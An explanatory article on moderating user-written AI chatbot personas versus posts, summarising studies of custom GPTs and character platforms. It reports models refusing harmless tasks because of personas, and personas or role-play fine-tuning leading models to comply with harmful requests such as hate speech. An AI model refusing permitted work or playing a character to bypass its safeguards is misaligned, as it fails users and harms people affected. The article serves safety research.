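# Moderating user-written AI personas compared with moderating user-generated content

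## What is a user-written persona, and how does it differ from a post?

A user-written persona is a character or custom chatbot that a person defines in ordinary text. A large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, plays the persona in conversation. The person who writes the persona is its author, and the people who talk to it are its chatting users. The author may be one of these users, or may never learn what anyone said to the persona. On Character.AI, the best-known service of this kind, anyone can add a character, and the characters include real people, figures from fiction and newly invented ones, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh Government guide for families.

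Platforms have long looked for user-published material that breaks their rules or the law, then removed it, hidden it or limited who sees it. They built these methods for static content, meaning posts, images and videos that are complete when someone publishes them. Users upload a persona through a similar form, and it appears in a similar searchable listing with a like count, but the upload contains only a description of a character who will speak later. If a persona encourages a teenager to self-harm, the sentences that do so are generated during the conversation rather than written beforehand.

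Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, according to a sworn declaration that its chief executive filed in court on 13 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Two years earlier it had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a New York Times figure cited in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026). The company barred under-18s from open-ended chat from 25 November 2025, according to *Character.AI*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. This may explain part of the fall, but Rijo could not tell from the declaration whether the count of 12 million predates the change. The company announced its bankruptcy filing on 12 October 2026 (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026) and named the winning bidder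 for the platform on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If a Delaware court approves the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, the buyer will receive existing characters and chat histories, except those of under-18s.

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a paper by Wei, Zhang and Tyson for a security conference in February 2026, lists 102.8 million monthly visits for JanitorAI, a rival with many adult-oriented characters. The figure comes from a website index, the paper gives no date for it, and it counts repeat visits by the same person. The least visited of the 16 services in the paper's list is Botify AI, with 508,000 visits a month.

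OpenAI's GPT Store is part of ChatGPT, whose app reached one billion monthly users by June 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The store's audience can be no larger than that and is probably much smaller. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, the store's name for its chatbots. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. Authors can move to plugins, which also bundle instructions, reference files and connected apps, but according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, people who can use a public GPT will not necessarily get access to its replacement. Research on GPTs therefore describes a product in its last weeks, though the design will continue after GPTs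 are retired.

### The parts of a persona

The forms differ between services, but authors fill in much the same information on most of them. Here is an invented persona, a gardener called Bert, with every part filled in.

| Part | What Bert's author enters | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Bert Ogden, Plot 14 | Listing and model |
| Avatar | Drawing of an old man in a flat cap, leaning on a spade | Listing |
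| Public description | Forty years on the same allotment. Ask him about your beans. | Listing; on some services also the model |
| Hidden instructions | Bert is 71 and used to drive a bus. He is gruff but kind, and distrusts garden centres. He answers in two or three short sentences. He asks about the user's soil before he gives advice. | Model |
| Greeting | *Bert looks up from his leeks.* You'll be the new one on Plot 15. What are you putting in? | Chatting user and model |
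| Sample dialogue | Asked when to sow carrots, Bert says: "When you could sit on that soil in your trousers and not complain." | Model |
| Background file | A two-page sowing calendar for northern England | Model, when a question calls for it |
| Tags | gardening, comedy, England | Search |
| Visibility setting | Public | Platform |

The persona prompt is the text sent to the model, and users chatting with the persona often see little of it. On JanitorAI, the public biography is never sent to the model, so Bert's biography there does not shape his answers. JanitorAI's *The Basics* tells authors to put traits, appearance and backstory in a separate "Personality" box. Wei and colleagues found that most characters and platforms do not reveal the full personality definition. GPTs have suggested opening questions instead of a greeting like Bert's, and OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* says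 an author can attach up to 20 files of 512 megabytes each. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) points out that users and outside reviewers cannot see a GPT's instructions or files.

Users often write very little when they create a persona. Character.AI allows a "long description" of 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000, but when Lee and Joseph collected some three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025, only 33% of the personas had a long description and 4% had a definition. The 4% figure may be too low, since a web crawler cannot collect a definition that its author keeps private. If it is roughly right, a typical Character.AI persona consists of a name, a tagline and a greeting. A moderator could read all of that in half a minute but would learn little about how the character behaves an hour into a conversation, because the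 model has to supply almost everything else.

### From a message to a reply

Suppose a chatting user types "Can I plant beans yet?" to Bert. The platform's software starts a block of text with its own instructions, for example a rule against explicit content. It adds the persona prompt, then the conversation so far, beginning with the greeting, and then the new question. The model takes in the whole block and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. In symbols:

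y ~ M( · | s, p, h, u )

Here s stands for the platform's instructions, p for the persona prompt, h for the conversation so far and u for the user's new message. M is the base model, the language model that plays the persona, together with its sampling settings. The dot stands for all the replies M could give, the vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that the actual reply y is drawn at random from those replies.

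The model carries nothing over from one message to the next, so the software must assemble the block again each time. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, a manual page for a program that runs personas on a model of the user's choice, gives the clearest account of what goes in. The name, description, personality and scenario accompany every request. The greeting goes in once, as the first line of the chat. The author's sample dialogue stays only until the chat history fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The exchange between user and model takes up more of the block as the conversation lengthens. In SillyTavern's example, a persona of 1,000 tokens in a 2,048-token window leaves room for about three exchanges. Most platforms now offer far larger windows, which postpones the effect.

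If the chatting user dislikes a reply, they can usually ask for another, and the same s, p, h and u will produce a different y. Persistence makes unlikely replies considerably easier to get, since a reply with a 2% chance of appearing on any one draw has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Many services also let the user edit the reply. Whatever they keep becomes part of h and gives the model a precedent to continue from.

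Character.AI's guide for authors, the *character book*, describes two more influences on a character's replies. Users can describe themselves in a profile that the model takes into account, which belongs with h in the formula. They can also rate replies with stars, and the ratings slowly change how the character responds, so past users affect M. The guide warns authors that a character built to play a word game may follow a user who changes the subject.

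### The harm rate

A persona's harm rate is the expected share of harmful replies over the messages that people really send it. Write D for the mix of conversations and messages that reach the persona, and let harm(y) be 1 if a reply breaks the rules and 0 if it does not. Then

H(p) = E[ harm(y) ], with (h, u) drawn from D and y from M( · | s, p, h, u ).

The E denotes an average over both draws. Suppose that of every 1,000 messages Bert gets, 990 are about vegetables and never lead to harm. The other ten ask him how to poison a neighbour's cat, and the model gives a usable answer to one of them. His harm rate is then 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. This rate can change even if Bert's author edits nothing. If the platform installs a model that answers five of the ten, the rate rises to 0.5%. If the model stays the same but someone posts a link to Bert on a forum whose members enjoy making him say vile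 things, 300 of every 1,000 messages might be about the cat, and the rate would be 3%.

The model behind a persona changes routinely. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and it automatically moves GPTs that used a retired model to a similar current one. Users can also override the model that a GPT's author recommends if they have access to others. Wei and colleagues report that users of some character platforms can choose the model and set its temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The same persona prompt can therefore produce harmful output at different rates, even on the same day, depending on the model and settings. A post shows every reader the same text unless its author edits it.

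Researchers outside the platforms cannot observe D because they have no access to other people's chats, so they measure something else. Wei and colleagues asked each character 50 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, opening a new chat for each question, and called the fraction of unsafe answers an "unsafety score". The average score across 16 platforms was 65.1%, but this is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a harmful reply. A character that fails 30 of its 50 questions scores 0.6. If only one real message in 1,000 resembles those questions, such messages add 0.06 percentage points to the character's harm rate. The test can also understate harm, because a persona may do well on isolated questions and badly in the fortieth message of an intimate conversation, which the test never reaches.

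Rodriguez and colleagues use a stricter rule. They call a GPT non-compliant if even one of its test replies violates the policy, because they want to know whether it can produce forbidden content. They do not determine how often it does.

### Who contributes, and where a platform can act

Four parties contribute to any reply. The author supplies p. The chatting user supplies u and, through earlier messages and choices, much of h. The platform writes s, ranks the listing and decides which models are on offer, and the model provider trains M. One company can be both platform and model provider. OpenAI runs both the GPT Store and the models behind it, and Character.AI's models are going to its new owner along with the website. None of the four writes the reply itself, and the author may be the least able to know about it, since OpenAI does not let the builders of GPTs see users' conversations.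 When a GPT misbehaves, the cause may lie in the base model, the author's instructions or an uploaded file, and an outsider who sees only the reply cannot easily tell which. Rodriguez and colleagues call this "attribution uncertainty".

A platform can intervene at five points, with different evidence at each. At publication, it has the persona's text and pictures but no conversations. It can review this material directly (static review) or send the persona trial messages and rate the answers (a behavioural test). OpenAI used a mix of automated and manual checks on GPTs before they entered the store. In search, a platform can keep a persona out of the results while leaving it online. Most of the services that Wei and colleagues describe ask new users whether they want to see adult characters and filter the listing accordingly.

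During the chat, the platform can check messages and replies as they come, which is its only chance to catch a harmful reply before anyone reads it. After a report, a moderator can review what the user complained about, but one transcript is a small sample, since the median character in Lee and Joseph's data had 373 interactions. Finally, the platform can warn, restrict or ban an account. For a post, this is nearly always the author's account, but a persona conversation involves two accounts, and the fault may lie with either. Character.AI's rule on under-18s, for instance, restricts them as chatting users, regardless of who wrote the characters.

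### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe the two kinds of mistake that any check makes. Suppose a service hosts 1,000 personas, of which 50 break its rules, and a classifier flags 60, of which 40 are real violations. Precision is the share of flagged personas that break the rules, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. When it is low, innocent authors lose their work. Recall is the share of rule-breaking personas that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. When it is low, harmful personas stay up. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 in this example. Wei and colleagues trained a model to identify less safe characters from features such as occupation and personality, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81.

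Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only five of the 1,000 personas broke the rules, the same classifier would catch four of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, so its precision would fall to 16%.

It is also less clear which personas belong among the 50. A moderator can decide whether a post violates a rule by looking at it, or at least argue about it with a colleague who is looking at the same post. To judge a persona, someone first has to choose a standard. Rodriguez and colleagues fail a persona for a single bad answer, so a persona with a 2% chance of a bad answer to each test prompt fails 18% of the time when tested with ten prompts and 87% of the time with a hundred. A platform could set a maximum harm rate instead, but it would have to estimate that rate from real conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

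### Content or software?

The content view holds that a persona is a kind of user content and that existing rules and tools are enough to moderate it. Lee and Joseph support this view well, noting that Character.AI fits a standard definition of social media, a web application on which people create and exchange user-generated content. Its users follow one another and like each other's characters. Much of what they make resembles fan fiction, except that one user sets the parameters of a story and another builds it with the model. Plenty of what a moderator would object to, such as a real person's name and photograph or a slur in the title, is also in the persona before anyone chats, so rules written for posts apply to it unchanged.

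On the software view, a persona is closer to a program, and a platform should judge it by what it does. Rodriguez and colleagues define compliance this way, as a property of a GPT's responses to a set of test prompts, partly because they cannot see the configuration. There is a deeper reason in the formula, where the persona prompt is one of four inputs to a random process. A reviewer who reads the prompt has not seen the output, just as reading an app's settings file is not the same as seeing the app run.

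A strong argument for the content view is that posts also depend on context and audience. "I'm going to kill you" is banter between two friends playing a video game, but a crime when a man sends it to his former wife. Tips on eating less are dull to most people but dangerous to someone with anorexia, and a recommendation system can start showing an old post to the second group overnight. If a post's harm rate were defined as the share of views in which it does damage, that rate would change over time too. Moderators manage even though they have never been able to judge text by itself.

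This reply is right about D, the people and the circumstances, but weaker on M. The meaning of a post may shift with its readers, but no platform rewords every post on its site in one evening, which is roughly what happens to personas when a company retires a model. Measurement could therefore partly settle the disagreement. If the content view is correct, harmful replies should come mainly from personas whose text already looks bad, and the same persona should behave much alike on different models. If the software view is correct, personas with innocuous text should produce a good share of the harm, and switching models should shift the harm rates of thousands of personas at once.

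## Does the harmful output come from the persona or from the model?

Both the persona and the model contribute, and how much each contributes depends on the model. In OpenAI's GPT Store, plain GPT-4 failed most of the tests that custom GPTs failed, which suggests that the base model caused most of those failures. On character platforms, personas gave unsafe answers far more often than general-purpose models did, but the researchers had no persona-free version of the platforms' own models for comparison. In experiments that changed only the persona, the effect was large on some models and much smaller on others.

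Whether harmful output comes from the persona or the model matters to a moderator because removing a persona removes only what its author contributed. If the base model would have given the same answer anyway, a user can still get it from another persona or without one.

### Custom GPTs and plain GPT-4

Rodriguez and colleagues searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", because OpenAI's rules forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, breaches of other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. The search returned 821 GPTs, of which 782 completed the test. For each one, GPT-4o read the title and description and wrote five blunt requests for something the relevant rule prohibits. GPT-4o also judged the answers against OpenAI's one-line rules, which the researchers had expanded with criteria and examples.

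In all, 459 GPTs (58.7%) gave at least one answer that broke a rule. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Popularity made almost no difference to the rate.

A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke a rule. If each answer independently had a 16% chance of breaking a rule, about 58% of GPTs would fail (1 − 0.84⁵). Working backwards from the share of GPTs that failed in each group gives a failure rate per answer of about 54% for the romantic GPTs and 1.5% for the cybersecurity ones. These are rough estimates because they assume that all GPTs in a group are alike, which they are not.

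In a small check of GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts on 40 answers labelled by one annotator reached an F1 score of 0.975, which amounts to about one disagreement. Three researchers had first labelled 30 answers to test whether people agree with each other. Half were answers to direct requests and half to requests framed as a story or role play. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.826 for the direct requests and 0.126 for the role-play ones, so the researchers dropped role play from the main study. That was sensible, since a judge cannot be accurate when people do not agree on the right answer. But character platforms are built for role play, and the result suggests that moderators there will often disagree about the same reply.

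To find out where the failures came from, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same prompts to ChatGPT running plain GPT-4. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets.

| | GPT-4 failed | GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPTs failed 382 sets, and plain GPT-4 also failed 348 (91%) of those. GPT-4o's results were almost identical. The overall failure rate was 55.5% for the custom GPTs and 52.6% for GPT-4. The researchers conclude that most violations come from the base model and that customisation tends to amplify them.

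The any-failure rule hides differences in how often the custom GPTs and the base model failed. A GPT that answered all five requests badly and a base model that answered only one badly both count as failures, so the pair is included in the 348. Doubling the failure rate per answer from 40% to 80% would raise the share of failing GPTs only from 92% to nearly 100%. The prompts also gave the base model part of the persona, because GPT-4o wrote them from each GPT's description. A base model asked to act as a girlfriend has, in effect, received a very short persona. Replies also vary at random, so some sets would have been classified differently on a second run. The 14 sets on which the custom GPT did better give a rough idea of how many.

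The romance rule forbids GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so it applies to what the author built. Plain GPT-4 may play along with a flirtatious user without being dedicated to romance. An author who publishes a loving girlfriend persona has therefore broken the rule even if plain GPT-4 would have written the same reply. This makes the 91% figure weak evidence of who is to blame for failures in romance, the category with the most of them.

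Individual cases point to both the persona and the model. Several romantic GPTs inserted links to outside services advertising similar chatbots, which the base models never did, so the links must come from the GPTs' authors. By contrast, one widely used GPT was advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, yet it wrote a complete university essay on request, though its author had apparently done nothing to encourage this.

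Customisation looks worse under adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports that custom GPTs were more vulnerable to such prompts than OpenAI's base models. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe by design?*, tested 14,904 custom GPTs and concluded that they often inherit or amplify the base models' weaknesses. Perhaps a persona matters little when the model would clearly comply or refuse, and more when a prompt has already brought it close to complying.

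### Characters on 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues took 100 popular characters from each of their 16 platforms, and another 100 at random from the default listing. They used the 5,000 questions labelled "attack enhanced" in SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests in 16 categories, including toxic content, fraud and privacy infringement. These questions are harder for a model to handle safely. Each character got 50 of them, so the popular characters on each platform together received all 5,000, as did the random ones. In total, the researchers put 160,000 questions to 3,200 characters.

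The team asked every question twice in a row in a new chat, joined the two answers and judged them as one. Some platforms cut replies short, and asking again often made the character continue. Some characters also open with a fixed line whatever the user types. Repeating the question deals with both problems, but it also gives a character two chances to say something unsafe. If each answer independently had a 40% chance of being unsafe, the pair would be unsafe 64% of the time. The actual increase is probably much smaller, since a second answer tends to resemble or continue the first. The paper describes the same method for the general-purpose models but does not mention the repetition there.

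MD-Judge, the benchmark's automatic judge, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. On 500 answers that the researchers labelled themselves, it had a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.884. The researchers did not count adult content against characters whose platform allows it.

Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 17.7% unsafe answers, compared with 65.1% for the platforms. The safest platform, LoveScape, gave just under 39% unsafe answers, while every general-purpose model gave less than 25%. The judge's errors are too small to explain this gap. The gap was especially wide for unfair representation and for spreading false beliefs, where the rate of unsafe answers was close to zero for the general-purpose models and about 60% for the median platform.

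Refusals also made up a small part of the characters' safe answers on most platforms, with JanitorAI the main exception at 28%. Rare refusals may contribute to the high unsafe rate but cannot fully explain it, because two of Meta's Llama models refused in fewer than 10% of their safe answers and were still far safer than any platform.

Characters on the same platform differed by more than chance would explain. When the researchers divided the questions among 100 identical copies of a general model, the copies' scores varied about as much as expected by chance. The characters' scores varied more than that on all 16 platforms. To see which traits went with unsafe answers, the researchers subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores. Here are some of the differences, next to the gap between the least safe and safest platforms.

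| Comparison | Difference in unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Joyland and LoveScape | about 41 percentage points |
| Cruel and humble characters | about 23 points |
| Villains and the average for their platform | more than 15 points |
| Enemies and acquaintances of the user | about 13 points |
| Popular and random characters, on the platforms with the clearest gap | up to 10 points |

The choice of platform therefore matters more than any of these traits, though the traits also matter. Popular characters were less safe on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. These results all compare group averages. A single character's score is based on 50 questions, so chance alone can move it by about 13 points in either direction.

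Some of the spread between platforms may come from persona authors rather than models, because platforms attract different authors. A platform with many villains will score badly partly because of those characters, and subtracting the platform's average also removes that part of the authors' contribution. The differences between traits may also partly reflect how the platform runs each character. For instance, a cruel character may be more likely to run in a platform's adult mode, which may use different instructions or a different model.

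The team's classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.81, used these traits along with popularity and the adult setting. To train and test it, the team labelled characters more than one standard deviation above the mean score as "unsafer" and those below the mean as "safer", and left out those in between. They reasoned that either label would be acceptable for these characters, so including them would inflate the accuracy. But if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the excluded characters make up about a third of the total, and a platform would have to decide what to do with them.

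Predictions for single categories were much weaker, with the best F1 scores ranging from 0.75 for security threats to 0.56 for defamation. A character's profile is therefore a fair guide to whether it is unusually unsafe in general, but a poor guide to which rule it will break.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the GPT Store, customisation added about three points to the failure rate, while on the character platforms, the gap between characters and general models was 47 points. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the scoring. Suppose Wei and colleagues had asked each character or model five questions and failed any that gave a single unsafe answer. A general model with a 17.7% unsafe rate would then fail 62% of the time, slightly more often than the custom GPTs did, and a character with a 65.1% rate would fail 99.5% of the time. The GPT Store's 58.7% is therefore closer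 to the result for general models than to the result for characters, although it looks closer to the characters' unadjusted 65.1%.

The studies also measured different things. Writing a student's essay breaks OpenAI's rule on academic dishonesty, but it is very different from most of the requests in SALAD-Bench. A model could easily do badly on one test and well on the other.

The choice of comparison model is a more serious problem. Rodriguez and colleagues compared custom GPTs with the kind of OpenAI models they run on. Character platforms often use their own models, adapted for role play and less restricted conversation, and Wei and colleagues had no persona-free version of these to test. Their 47-point gap therefore combines the effects of the user-written personas, the platforms' training and instructions, and any filters that were running. It shows that character platforms are much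 less safe than general chatbots on these questions, but not how much of the difference comes from the personas.

Both studies also relied on isolated questions, so neither covers long conversations.

### Changing the persona and keeping the model

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the model, which are mixed together on the platforms. An early experiment, by Deshpande and colleagues in 2023, found that giving a model a role could make its output more toxic. More recent experiments test the same model with and without a persona, and several also compare different models.

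*PersonaHate* (2026) describes a way of producing artificial hate speech for research on detecting it. Models usually refuse such requests, so the paper tests whether a persona changes that. It compares 3,400 direct requests with 3,400 requests made through personas on each of three models. These are the shares of requests that the models did not refuse:

| Model | Without a persona | With a persona |
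|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The table also shows why it is risky to attribute a percentage of the harm to the persona. GPT-4o mini gives harmful answers 70.5% of the time when playing a persona. Removing the persona eliminates 95% of those answers, while keeping the persona and switching to Claude 3 Haiku eliminates 83%. The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because most of these answers required both a persona that prompted them and a model that complied.

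The persona effect in this experiment may be somewhat too large, because the test recognised refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", which a model refusing in a character's voice may not use. An answer can also be harmless without being a refusal. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) asked a model playing Michael Scott, the hapless manager from the television comedy *The Office*, how to snipe a politician. The model interpreted this as a question about exposing the politician's lack of connection with ordinary people.

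That study had seven models play eight fictional characters and compared them with the same models without a persona. At the start of a conversation, the models playing characters complied with more unsafe requests and also refused more harmless ones. The gap between models with and without a persona was smaller in larger models, though it did not disappear, and it narrowed as the conversation went on.

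Even a short personality description, with no villain or backstory, can make a model give more unsafe answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, wrote 25 descriptions of about 50 words each, for instance of someone careless and disagreeable. They put about 380 harmful requests to four models playing these personalities. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time without a persona and 17% of the time on average with one. The other three models averaged between 25% and 32% with a persona.

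Individual personalities varied widely around the average. In one check on Llama, a conscientious and agreeable personality gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of requests, hardly more than the plain model, while another personality reached 41.4%. So even on the same model, a short description can matter as much as the choice between the best and worst platforms in the study of character services. The personalities also ranked similarly for safety across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). A platform that changes models could therefore expect its riskier kinds of persona to stay riskier, but it would have to measure the failure rates again.

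When Li and colleagues added sample dialogue, five harmless exchanges in the personality's style, the unsafe share on Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 32% to 3%. It fell much less on Alibaba's two Qwen models, from 25% to 23% and from 29% to 23%. Part of the benefit probably comes from the examples themselves, since harmless exchanges without a persona also made Llama slightly safer. People who create personas on character platforms write their own sample dialogue, and they don't have to keep it harmless.

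A persona can also make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a set of adversarial requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

Personas had less influence in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, an experiment by Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They gave 16 open models 15 personas based on gender, race, religion or disability, then asked the models to do harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text is. On that task, models wrongly refused between 0% and 87% of requests, depending on the model. Across all tasks, the average rate of wrongful refusal for each persona ranged only from about 4% to 15%. Persona generally mattered less in more capable models. However, the study measured unnecessary refusals, and its personas were single demographic labels such as "a Black person", so it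 gives little reason to expect equally small effects from a sadistic character with a long backstory.

### Changing the model and keeping the persona

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite comparison in *CompanionSafe*, having ten models play the same characters across 1,300 combinations of a simulated user, a companion character and a situation. Another model played the user and tried to provoke a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The model under test saw only the character's description and the conversation. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

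The average share of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. When only a single exchange was compared, the range was 1.2% to 23.2%. This is a cleaner comparison because in longer conversations the simulated user also reacts to what each model says. There were safe and unsafe models both among those with published weights and among those without.

The models' ages may explain part of the range. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, averaged 36.5% on the same characters. The experiments that found the largest persona effects used GPT-4o mini and small open models, and Rodriguez and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also old. Their percentages are a poor guide to a persona running on a current model from a leading company, though they may still be reasonable estimates for smaller services that choose a cheap or permissive model.

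Liao and colleagues ran the ten models on identical characters, and the worst model produced about 11 times as many unsafe conversations as the best. A platform that switched from the worst model to the best would probably prevent more harm than it could by deleting its worst few hundred personas. Liao and colleagues did not run the models without a character, so their experiment doesn't show how much the persona contributes.

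### Training a model for role play

Many character platforms use a persona prompt and also fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples so that it stays in character. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects safety by training 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to play one role. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the trained versions refused 74.8% on average.

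Refusal rates varied widely by role. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of requests. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, the physicist Stephen Hawking 88.9%, and Queen Catherine, a ruler in a historical drama, 94.0%. Villains and cruel characters also did worst on the character platforms.

The researchers also developed a training method that limits the damage. For each training example, with request x and reply y, they calculate two scores:

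s_role = log [ π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

s_unsafe = log [ π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π_ref is the original model, π_role is the same model with a description of the role in its instructions, and π_unsafe has the role description plus instructions to behave unsafely. Each score measures how much more likely the reply becomes under the new instructions. If s_unsafe is higher than s_role, the example teaches unsafe behaviour more than it teaches the role, and the method marks it as risky. Training then uses all the examples, with a penalty whenever the model's behaviour on the risky ones drifts from the original's.

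Zhao and colleagues tried this on ten roles and three base models. The table gives the average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests.

| Base model | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The penalty restored more than half of the lost refusals in each case, and the models played their roles about as well as they did after ordinary training. A platform can therefore have convincing characters without the full loss of safety, at least on models of this size.

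Fine-tuning is a plausible reason for the gap between character platforms and general chatbots, but we can't tell from these results how much of the gap it explains. Each model in the experiment learned a single role, whereas a platform normally uses one model for thousands of characters. Fine-tuning also makes the persona harder to separate from the model, since Freddy Krueger's character is now in the model's weights rather than in a prompt that a moderator could read or delete. If a platform trains its shared model on dialogue from many violent characters, that training could also affect how the model plays a gentle gardener whose author has never heard of them.

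### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would take a few hundred real personas and run all of them on several models. The models should include a platform's own role-play model and the general model from which the platform made it. Every model should also answer the questions with no persona, and with a bland persona of ordinary length, to see whether playing any character at all makes a difference. Write r(p, M) for the share of unsafe answers when model M plays persona p, and r(0, M) for the share without a persona. Then

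effect of the persona on model M = r(p, M) − r(0, M)

effect of changing from model M to model N = r(p, N) − r(p, M)

Researchers would have to keep the platform's instructions and filters the same throughout, or test them separately. They should also repeat each question and report the rate of unsafe answers, to distinguish a persona that always fails from one that fails only once.

An experiment with 200 personas, five models, 50 questions and three repetitions would produce 150,000 answers, slightly fewer than the number of questions in the study of character platforms. Rodriguez and colleagues paid $6.07 to have GPT-4o judge the answers from 782 GPTs. At that rate, judging the answers in this experiment would cost about $230, plus the cost of generating them. The main obstacle is that outsiders can rarely see full persona prompts or run a platform's model without its instructions.

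Anyone with an account could test this by creating a character with a name, a neutral greeting and no personality, then asking it the same 50 questions as the platform's popular characters. On Joyland, 80% of the popular characters' answers were unsafe. If the blank character's rate were also about 80%, that would suggest the unsafe answers come mostly from the platform's model and instructions. If it were closer to the general models' 18%, they would more likely come from what users write for their characters.

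## Can a persona be judged by reading it?

Reading a persona is enough to judge it when a rule concerns what an author may write or build. If a platform bans characters who are sexual predators and an author describes a character as one, a moderator can remove the character without sending it a message. Reading is much less reliable for predicting what a persona will say in conversation, because the model supplies most of that. Platforms still review many personas this way, partly because software can search a million persona prompts without generating any replies, and the tools already exist for posts.

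### Word blocklists and their errors

The simplest of these tools is the word blocklist, a list of words or names that may not appear in a text. Suppose a forum wants to block "hoe" as an insult. Software that looks for those three letters also finds them in "shoes". Matching whole words fixes that but misses the plural. A regular expression, a compact way of writing a pattern, can cover both. For example, `\bhoes?\b` matches only "hoe" and "hoes" as whole words. Many filters also normalise the spelling first, for example by changing capitals to small letters and zeros to "o", so that "H0E" becomes "hoe". These methods still block posts about the garden tool. To allow them, the moderator has to add an exception, perhaps for posts that also contain "soil" or "weed", but then an insult in a post about cannabis gets through.

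Patterns work very well for rules about the characters on the screen. Every title on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit must end with a question mark, and the pattern `\?$` can check that without error. Insults and threats are harder to check because the offence depends on what the writer means.

Reddit's volunteer moderators write such rules for Automoderator, or Automod, a program that applies them to new posts and comments. Automod and user reports are still the two main ways Reddit brings possible violations to moderators' attention, according to *Think about it like you’re a firefighter* (2025). The main study of how Automod works in practice is *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), by Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, who worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 moderators, including Automod's creator. Jhaver had moderated several forums for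 four years and wondered whether automation could save time and spare moderators some of the strain of reading upsetting posts, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019).

It did both, but it also created new work. The few moderators with the skill to write rules had to keep updating them, according to the summary of the findings in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024). Moderators also lacked tools to check how often each keyword rule was right. *ModSandbox* (2022), based on surveys and interviews with Automod users, reports that moderators could not estimate what a rule would do before they switched it on, so they usually corrected it only after it had removed something harmless or missed something bad.

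Moderators at least control a word list completely and can see why it flagged a post, which matters to them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a machine-learning model that reported toxic comments on one Reddit forum. The forum's moderators asked for it to be shut down because it raised too many false alarms.

A language model can apply a written rule instead of a list of words. In an early study of Reddit, *LLM-Mod*, Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues (2024) found that their system correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke a rule. It tended to catch violations that a keyword search could also find and to miss more complex ones.

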